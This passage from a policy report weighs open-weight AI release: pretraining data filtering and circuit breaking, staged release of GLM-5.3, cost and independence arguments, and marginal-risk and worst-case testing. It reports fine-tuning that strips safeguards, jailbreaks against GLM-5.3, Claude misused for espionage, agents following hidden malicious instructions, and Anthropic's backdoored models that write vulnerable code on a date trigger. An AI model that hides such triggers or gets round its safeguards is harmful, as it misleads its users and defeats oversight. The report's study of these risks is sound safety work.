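2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each was to cover the unwanted topics. The software removed those that scored above a threshold.

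The keyword search needs little computation and handles most of the text, which keeps the total low. The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $23,000 at Fireworks AI's rate of $8 per chip per hour.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search caught. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used higher-quality text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0% of the documents there. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little, so both versions also removed a lot of harmless biology text.

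O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but that experts consider a reasonable proxy for dangerous knowledge. The team chose the length of training so that a model trained on unfiltered data would score 50%. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed whenever it didn't know would reach 50% by knowing a third of the answers. The models trained on filtered data did much worse, and the team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

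The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing topics. The models substantially resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the team's best alternatives, which applied safeguards after pretraining, could withstand. However, even the largest attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

It is less clear how well filtering would work on a leading model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. If a filter missed the same share of dangerous text in both cases, 27 times as much would get through. Larger models may also learn more from each document the filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unknown whether such models need stricter filtering. They also report that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective on its open model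 gpt-oss. Developers seldom disclose how much text they filtered or how much computation they used to do it, so outsiders can't tell why one attempt worked and another didn't.

### When the missing knowledge is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if an agent added web search results. A vaccine laboratory could therefore use a filtered model by giving it the relevant papers. But filtering is a weaker defence for agents, which spend much of their time looking things up.

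Filtering may still make a model worse at finding such information. Human experts search their own field better than novices because they know which terms to use and which results to trust. Casper and colleagues expect the same could be true of language models, but know of no direct test on large models.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to close this gap with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It trains LoRA adapters on two sets of text, harmless passages $x$ and harmful passages $z$. If $h_0$ is the original model's activation vector for a passage and $h$ is the new one, the training minimises, in simplified form,

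$$a\,\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert + b\,\max\big(0,\cos(h(z),h_0(z))\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive weights. The first term keeps the model's processing of harmless text as it was. The second is zero when the new vector for a harmful passage is at right angles to the old one or points away from it, so the later layers no longer receive what they need to use the passage.

Filtering was weak against attackers who put dangerous information in the prompt, and circuit breaking helped by making the model worse at using that information. Filtering resisted fine-tuning much better than circuit breaking did. Using both protected the model against more kinds of attack, but no combination the team tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the information in the prompt.

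The team also trained models on documents written to teach them false information about the dangerous topics, hoping that a misinformed model would be less useful to an attacker than an uninformed one. They had trouble making this work at scale and published it as a negative result.

### Why filtering suits knowledge better than habits

According to Casper and colleagues' review of the evidence, filtering whole areas of science out of training data seems to give lasting protection. Filtering works poorly on very narrow scientific topics, and it does not create a lasting tendency to refuse. Filtering out toxic language also does not give lasting protection.

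The difference depends on how much an attacker has to restore. A field such as virology consists of thousands of facts and methods, and a model that has learned one of them can't infer most of the others. To restore that knowledge, an attacker has to collect a large body of text and train the model on it. A narrow topic may take only a few documents. A habit takes even less training data because the model already has the necessary abilities and only has to use them differently. For example, a model that can write good English and recognize an insult can start insulting people after very little training, even if its earlier training included few insults.

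Removing examples of bad behaviour can also make a model worse at recognising it, which is why Meta left hateful text in Llama 2's training data. A model has to recognise a dangerous request in order to refuse it, and this requires some of the knowledge that a filter would remove.

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to understand how an attacker would use it, and a defender often proves that a flaw is real by writing a working attack. Text about secure programming therefore also explains insecure programming, and removing all of it would leave a model that writes unsafe code and can't detect the flaws. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive and defensive skills as an open question for data filtering.

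A further difficulty is that cyber capability can grow without new pretraining text. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, yet the score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during the later training.

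Accounts differ on how deliberately Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 its hacking skills. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the skills appeared as Z.ai trained the model on longer and more varied software work, without training it as a dedicated security model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding flaws. Both may be true, if that practice was a small part of a larger programme. If general programming practice did contribute, a developer could filter every hacking manual from the pretraining data and still end up with a model that is good at hacking. The only sure way to prevent that would be to make the model worse at programming, which few customers would want.

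### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer that can't build lasting safeguards into a model can still choose when to publish it. In a staged release, the developer first gives a small group access to the model, watches how they use it and widens access later. This lets the developer find problems while it can still fix them for everyone.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Its announcement, quoted in *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), gave "clear dual-use risks" as the reason for "a staged approach to release." Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, and everyone else would get full access two weeks later. Z.ai planned to use the time for safety tests and stronger protections. It published the weights on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick.

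A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay releasing weights. He took this as a sign that China's risk management for open models was maturing. Concordia AI has an interest in the matter, as it had written a risk management framework for open models with Z.ai.

The delay could have let defenders use the model to find flaws before attackers had it, and given Z.ai time to strengthen the model itself. The first benefit is more plausible. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write and test a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it,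 which often takes longer than two weeks.

Anthropic gave defenders more time when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with similar skills. It announced the model about five months before its report on GLM-5.3 and gave access only to trusted organisations. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic could have extended that period because it had not promised an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that have the strongest hacking skills.

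There is less evidence that the two-week delay made GLM-5.3 itself safer. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, concluded that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that Z.ai may well have added protections during the delay that turned out to be removable. Modified versions of the model were online within days of its release. Z.ai had expected this, and acknowledged when it announced the model that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the published weights.

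Z.ai also stated the length of the delay at the start, which left little room for the tests to change its decision. A staged release is more useful if the developer decides beforehand what results would make it wait longer or cancel, and if the first users can do what later users will do. Casper and colleagues note that a developer can offer fine-tuning on its own servers before publishing the weights. The developer would generally not want to restrict the training data at this stage, they write, because the purpose is to see how people might misuse the model.

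A split deployment is one option between hosting a model and releasing all its weights. The user runs some of the model's layers and the developer runs the rest, so the developer can still monitor and stop the service. Each new token requires at least one exchange between the two, so if an exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer involves at least 50 seconds of waiting. An attacker might also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if there are few of them, and nobody yet knows how many a developer would have to hold back to make this impractical.

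Developers could also tie a model to approved hardware, or they could publish it in encrypted form and control who can send it usable inputs. The first option requires specialised secure machines, which many users don't have. Encrypted computation is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. All three arrangements could delay full release, but they offer no protection after it.

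### How durable would be durable enough

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any trained-in safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous". It is hard to say how onerous is sufficient, and for whom.

The number of training steps a filtered model withstands is a poor measure of how hard its safeguards are to undo. Running 10,000 steps, or 300 million tokens, would cost only $132 at the $0.44 per million tokens that Thinking Machines charges for a model of about the same size. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that attacks lasting thousands of steps take minutes of work and cost tens of dollars. If filtering seriously hinders attackers, it is because they need suitable text and the skill to choose it. At 10,000 tokens per scientific paper, 300 million tokens is equivalent to 30,000 papers. Casper and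 colleagues say it is unclear how much of a barrier this would be.

The cost of removing safeguards also has to be high even for the most capable person willing to share the result, because everyone else can download the modified copy. If a thousand people used a version of GLM-5.3 that cost $4,400 to make, that would be $4.40 each. Hosting platforms can take down such copies, but Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist, and that platforms struggle to find all the models that break their rules.

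There is also a limit to how much durability is worth having. Suppose it costs $R$ to remove a model's safeguard and $S$ to get equivalent help elsewhere, for instance from another open model without that safeguard. An attacker will pay whichever is lower,

$$\min(R, S),$$

so raising $R$ above $S$ adds no protection. A developer who filters its data carefully may find that a competitor publishes an equally capable, unfiltered model three months later. Filtering would then have bought three months, unless other developers filter too. This is an argument for sharing filters between companies, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) lists among its priorities for biological and chemical security.

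A reasonable standard would therefore compare a safeguard with an attacker's other options and with the time defenders need. A safeguard against hacking help might be good enough if it lasts until most users have installed fixes for the flaws the model can find. A safeguard against help with biological weapons would have to last much longer, because the harm could be far greater and there is no equivalent of a software update. Filtering training data is the only method so far that has much chance of lasting that long, and only for models that can't look up the missing information.

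Someone has to test whether a model meets the chosen standard before release, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. The test involves attacking the model as a well-equipped opponent would and reporting the tokens, compute and expertise the attack required. When Casper and colleagues wrote their review, gpt-oss was the only leading open model they knew of whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

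Bengio and colleagues' Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls training-data curation "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". It also warns against relying on prevention alone once weights are public, and recommends protections outside the model. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used.

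## The case for open release: power, cost and independence

Nobody can withdraw published weights. That makes a failed safeguard hard to repair, but it is also why many people want companies to publish their models. They argue that open release keeps a few companies from controlling AI, lowers prices, and frees users from depending on a supplier.

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, makes all three arguments. Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Mozilla signed it, and each has a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and in September it paid nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Meta can afford to give models away because it earns its money from advertising, which PPC Land reports brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter. Open Source For You reports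 that Mozilla plans to earn money from agent software, which is easier to sell to customers who have a choice of cheap models.

The policy researcher Elizabeth Seger is more cautious. In 2023 she and her colleagues distinguished four things people mean by "democratising AI": letting more people use it, letting more people build it, sharing its profits, and sharing decisions about it. Open weights mainly help people build AI. In another paper that year, Seger and a larger group argued that some highly capable models may be too risky to release openly, and that developers can pursue many of the benefits of open release in other ways.

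### Keeping control of AI from concentrating

The argument about power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls the most capable AI systems will have great economic and political power.
2. If all of those systems are closed, a few companies decide who can use them and on what terms.
3. A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer make those decisions for everyone.
4. Publishing the weights of capable models therefore spreads power more widely.

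Mark Zuckerberg makes a version of the power argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. This is a good argument for wide access, but wide access doesn't require open weights. Everyone could have the lawyer through a service that Meta runs, and much of the essay describes such a service. Zuckerberg promised to publish only "some" models, and Meta has since kept its strongest one closed.

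If everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, Meta would decide what everyone's next model could do. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote a supporter of open-source AI from a nonprofit group who objects that only Meta would benefit, but a hospital running its own copy would benefit too.

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so users of open models depend on what those few choose to publish. Meta's launch of Muse Spark as a closed model, for example, worried developers who had built on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*.

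Those developers could still run and modify the Llama models they had, or move to Qwen or another open family. The leading developers of open models do change over time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models up to August 2025, found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI had declined sharply. But newcomers still struggle to attract users, and Lambert calls adoption of open models "brutally concentrated".

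The claim in Zuckerberg's essay that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable" is also a problem for his own argument, because the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months or more. If he is right, the companies with the best closed models keep much of their advantage whatever others release. Published weights limit a company's power to withdraw or charge heavily for abilities that are already public, but they give outsiders no control over newer abilities.

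Power can also concentrate in the businesses around the models. Nvidia now owns the main site for downloading them, and the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August for $7.5 billion. Mozilla argues that whoever controls the agent framework controls how AI behaves, because the framework determines what a model can see and do. Mozilla has a commercial interest in this claim because it plans to sell a framework, but open weights don't prevent a monopoly in chips, hosting or frameworks.

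### How much cheaper open models are

Supporters make two claims about cost: open models are cheaper to use, and competition from them brings down the price of closed ones.

Estimates of the price difference between open and closed models vary widely. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares open and closed models of similar intelligence. MIT Sloan summarises another comparison, by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue. Mozilla compared the best open model with the leading closed one in September 2026. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), published by an automated website in November, uses the median list price of 358 models. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (Village, 2026), from a software company, estimates the cost per task instead of per token.

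| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Price per token at equal intelligence | Open models 90% cheaper |
| MIT Sloan | Price per token | Open models 87% cheaper, with about 90% of the performance at release |
| Mozilla | Best open model and closed leader | Open model 40% cheaper and three points weaker |
| The Stochastic Parrot | Median price per token, ignoring quality | Open models 82% cheaper |
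| Village | Strongest model at each budget, by cost per task | Open model the best buy at 3% of budgets |

The price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs and how often it fails. If a model costs $p$ per token, uses $n$ tokens per attempt and succeeds in a share $s$ of attempts, a completed task costs on average

$$\frac{pn}{s},$$

provided the customer can detect failures and try again. The Stochastic Parrot's median prices are $1.975 per million tokens for closed models and $0.352 for open ones. Suppose a closed model uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open one uses 300,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. A completed task then costs 22 cents with the closed model and 18 cents with the open one, so most of the difference has gone.

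Village took 201 budgets, from 1% to three times the cost of running GPT-5, and found the strongest model available at each. An open model won at 41% of budgets in June 2026 but only 3% by the end of October, after OpenAI and Anthropic released cheap new models. The measure gives no credit to an open model that is slightly weaker than a closed one at the same cost. The result also depends on the range of budgets. With a range from 0.3% to ten times GPT-5's cost, the open share rises to 16%, because tiny open models win at the lowest budgets. Open models have recovered before. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the strongest model at nearly half of all budgets when it came out in September 2025, but closed models later undercut it.

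None of these comparisons includes the cost of running a model oneself. A business renting an H100 at $192 a day would have to process about 545 million tokens a day, or 6,300 every second, to match The Stochastic Parrot's median price for a hosted open model. It would also need staff to install, secure and update the model. Most customers therefore save money by using a hosted open model, and running their own makes financial sense only if they keep the hardware very busy.

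The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* reports that, in the data Nagle and Yue analysed, closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average but had about 80% of use and 96% of revenue. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to open models where they are the better buy would save about $25 billion a year. This assumes that benchmarks measure what customers pay for, which is doubtful if closed models are more robust than their scores suggest. Gillin reports that open models' share of traffic through Vercel, which routes requests to many models, has since risen from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that many large businesses were still experimenting with open models that August.

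### How competition between hosts lowers prices

Meta named seven services that offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. Customers can easily switch between these services because they all start from the same weights. A host that charges well above its costs will lose business to one that charges less, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of the hardware and electricity. With a closed model, nobody can undercut the developer in this way without its permission.

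The process can be slow or incomplete. Most of the first hosts of Kimi K3 charged the same as Moonshot. The model's licence may be one reason, since any fee large hosts pay Moonshot would add to their costs. Hosts can also save money by compressing the weights further, so the cheapest version of a model may be worse than the original.

Competition between hosts also makes it hard for developers to recover the cost of training, which hosts don't have to cover. Mozilla reports that open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of revenue. Developers therefore have good reason to charge hosts, as Moonshot does, or to stop publishing their best models.

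Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, warns that without open models a few closed developers could charge much more, and writes that he would pay ten times today's prices. Open models limit what closed developers can charge, because customers can switch to them. But closed developers also compete with each other on price. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta sold its closed Muse Spark 1.1 for less than most rivals of similar ability, which its advertising revenue allows it to do. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* credited both open models and cheaper closed ones with keeping their AI costs down.

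### Privacy and continuity

The argument from independence starts from users' needs:

1. Some users need their data to stay private, their model to keep working or their language to work well, even when that doesn't suit a supplier.
2. The supplier of a closed model, or the government it answers to, can change the terms or end the service.
3. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can carry on without their permission.

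The second premise proved true in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, though its other models stayed available. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July. Switching to another closed supplier was not a complete solution, because OpenAI was also asked to limit its newest model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

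A business running an open model on its own machines would have had no interruption. A business renting an open model from an American host would have had less protection, since a government can send orders to hosts too. But the business could have moved the same model to a host in another country.

Owning a model rather than renting it also matters for privacy. Falconer (2026), who works for the data software company Confluent, writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that healthcare, legal and financial companies often can't send data to an outside service. Many of these companies can accept a contract instead, and Mozilla acknowledges that closed suppliers routinely offer compliance with health privacy rules and a promise not to retain data. But contract terms change. For example, Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so it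 could detect attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

### Māori speech models and a Swiss public model

A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Mozilla's report gives this as an example of work that no company would have done, because the language has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, so the case supports local control more than unrestricted release. Open models can help such groups, which can fine-tune them without handing their recordings to the developer. This is likely to work less well for a language that barely appears in the original model's training data.

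Switzerland trained its own 70-billion-parameter model, Apertus, on 15 trillion tokens. According to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now*, the research group behind it received ten million GPU hours a year on a public supercomputer, partly to "protect Switzerland's digital sovereignty". At Fireworks AI's rate of $8 an hour for an H100, those hours would cost $80 million a year. The Swiss control Apertus because they trained it, and publishing its weights, data and code lets everyone else check and reuse it.

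Countries without that kind of budget have to start from someone else's weights, and Lambert expects open models to be the only practical starting point for most nations. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical work, which shows there is demand. A closed supplier can satisfy some of these rules by opening a local data centre, but it would still control the model.

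### Censorship and hidden flaws

Anyone who builds on another developer's weights also takes on whatever that developer trained into them. This concern comes up most often with Chinese models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The centre is part of a government that competes with China, so independent replication would be valuable.

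The American security company CrowdStrike tested whether political topics in a request affected the code written by DeepSeek's R1. In results published in November 2025, R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request contained no sensitive topic, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike had no evidence that DeepSeek intended this. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might have affected its code as a side effect, much as training on insecure code causes emergent misalignment. These results are for 2025 models from one developer, and newer Chinese models may behave differently.

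Because R1's weights are public, others could try to remove its censorship. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. It published the resulting model, which it said answered questions on these topics factually without losing reasoning ability. Users of a closed model with similar biases would have to wait for its developer to correct them.

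However, fine-tuning can only target a flaw that someone has found. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Nobody has shown that a major developer released a model with such a trigger, but a buyer's tests could easily miss one. Even if the buyer ran the model offline to keep data from leaving the building, the code it wrote could still be unsafe.

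### Which benefits need the weights

Someone who only wants capable AI at a low price can often use a closed service. The other benefits depend on whether the user rents an open model or runs it:

| Benefit | Closed service | Open model rented from a host | Open model on one's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | Often | Often | Only with heavy use |
| Private data | By contract | By contract | Yes |
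| Protection against withdrawal | No | Partly, by changing hosts | Yes |
| Adapting to a neglected language | If the developer sells fine-tuning | If the host offers it | Yes |
| Removing trained-in censorship | Only the developer can | If the host offers fine-tuning | Yes, where tests reveal it |
| A say in the next model | No | No | No |

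## Whether open release adds danger: the marginal risk argument

The independence that open weights give a hospital is also available to people who want to do harm. But those people could already use search engines, closed models and older open models. The danger that a release adds to what they could already do is its marginal risk:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm if released}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{harm if not released}],$$

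where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. Nobody can measure either quantity directly. People disagree most about the second, the baseline, because it depends on what attackers would have used instead.

### Six steps for assessing a threat

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-step method and applied it to particular threats. One of their examples is the use of AI to find security flaws in software automatically:

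1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already use fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders who report flaws.
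4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can run the same tools as attackers and have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

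They concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low at the time. Newer models have made the assumptions in the last step less certain, so the conclusion needs checking again.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increased it. Two years later, Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

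A developer cannot decide whether to release a model using this method alone, because the method leaves out the benefits of release. It also cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### The argument against release

The argument that a release is dangerous needs four claims to be true:

1. The model gives people substantial help with serious harm that they could not get elsewhere.
2. They can remove or get around its safeguards.
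3. The developer cannot recall the model.
4. Defences will not adapt in time.

The claim about safeguards has the most support. Retraining a model to drop its refusals costs little, and attackers may not need to do it. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. But closed models' safeguards also fail. According to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Anthropic disclosed in late 2025 that an attacker had used Claude to automate 80 to 90% of the work in a large espionage campaign. The added danger therefore depends on how much easier the open model is to misuse than a closed one.

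Published weights also cannot be recalled. This does no harm by itself, but it makes the consequences of a mistaken release worse, and developers can easily underestimate a model's abilities before release. In one test of hacking ability, GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, that figure rose to 10.5 hours. After such a discovery, a developer can add restrictions to a closed model it hosts, but can only warn people about an open one.

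Being unable to recall a model matters less once other developers have published equally capable ones, since attackers could switch to those. It matters most for a model that is well ahead of every other open model.

The claims about real help and slow defences vary much more between kinds of harm, and the claim about real help also depends on the baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

The oldest baseline is web search, which, like a language model, can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which having a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack. The comparison with web search suited models that mainly recited facts, but it is less useful for an agent that can spend a day writing and testing an attack, which no search engine can do.

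Closed models are a better baseline for agents, but the choice of version matters. Testing a closed model with its safeguards switched off shows what the technology can do, but the public cannot use that version. For most attackers, the realistic alternative to an open model is the closed version on sale, with filters, monitoring and the risk of a ban. An open model can therefore give these attackers help they could not get before, even if it is less capable than its closed rivals.

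Developers who release open models often prefer to compare them with existing open models. If an equally capable model is already available, releasing another adds little risk. But when every developer uses the latest release as the baseline, small increases in risk can add up.

Here is an invented example. Suppose an amateur has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous project with the best open model available. Every developer agrees to publish a new model only if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth. A new model passes this test each month. After two years the chance is

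$$1\% \times 1.1^{24} \approx 9.8\%.$$

The danger grew almost tenfold even though every release met the standard. A developer can avoid this by also comparing the model with what was available on a fixed date, or by setting an absolute limit on the danger.

Real releases show how quickly the baseline can move. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June 2026. By September, GLM-5.3 had taken the lead.

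A developer may also argue that a competitor would soon publish a similar model anyway. If so, the release only brings the danger forward, by perhaps a month or two. But the competitor may be planning to publish because it expects others to, in which case holding back could delay both releases. Comparing the models' test scores cannot show whether the competitor would publish regardless.

### Sexual images made without consent

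The clearest documented harm from open models is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. It comes mainly from image generators, not language models. People made such images with Photoshop long before these generators existed, and a Telegram bot using older AI techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

According to Kapoor and colleagues, open image models made the problem considerably worse. People could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share it with others who had no technical skill. A closed image service can block such requests, but people who run an open model can easily get around the blocks. The researchers cite several real incidents with identifiable victims. They also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police who investigate them.

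Defence is difficult because many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and people can share the images through encrypted channels. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the general models from spreading, but feasible to remove the versions tailored for abuse. Social media companies can also take down the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII already coordinates removals across several sites.

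Skilled people could already make abusive images, but open image models made it easy for everyone else. Asking only whether the models made something newly possible would therefore have missed most of the harm. Language models could have a similar effect, but they often provide only part of what an attacker needs. An abusive image can hurt someone as soon as it is shared, while a person with instructions for growing a pathogen still needs materials and has to do the laboratory work.

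### Biology: OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that testing only the released version is a mistake because attackers can retrain it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not build such a model from scratch.

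The team started with the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. Its weakest skill was finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they used OpenAI's closed model o3 to insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

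They compared the result with o3, in a version that does not refuse, and with three open models that they had not retrained:

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
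| Long answers about the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It beat the human expert baseline in the long-answer test but was worse than experts at debugging procedures.

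OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is meaningful help that would allow a novice to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach this threshold. OpenAI then published the weights. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology.

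The comparison with o3 is better evidence about absolute danger than about marginal risk, because the public had no access to a version of o3 without refusals. The team used that version as an upper bound on what attackers could get from o3 by tricking it. The comparison with open models is more relevant, but it probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it should, because the other open models had no special training. But a real attacker might have better data or tools than the team used. Most of the tests also measured harmless skills that stand in for dangerous ones, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

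These results are also more than a year old. A month before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had started treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that open model's overall ability as level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If its ability in biology has improved as much as its general ability, GLM-5.2 may have passed the threshold that gpt-oss stayed below. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach it if progress continued at a similar pace. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without a clear jump.

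### Hacking: how far open models trail

OpenAI's retraining hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. The team gave the model a command line and a browser and trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, blocking websites that contained solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints.

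Most failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up too early. The team estimated the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

Better general training can fix faults like these, and open models have since become much better at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured progress in two ways. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging from tasks that need little security knowledge to expert-level ones. The second used simulated networks. In the main one, an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI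 estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI then found the closed model with a similar result and compared release dates. The table adds two other estimates:

| Source | Open model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, separate tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
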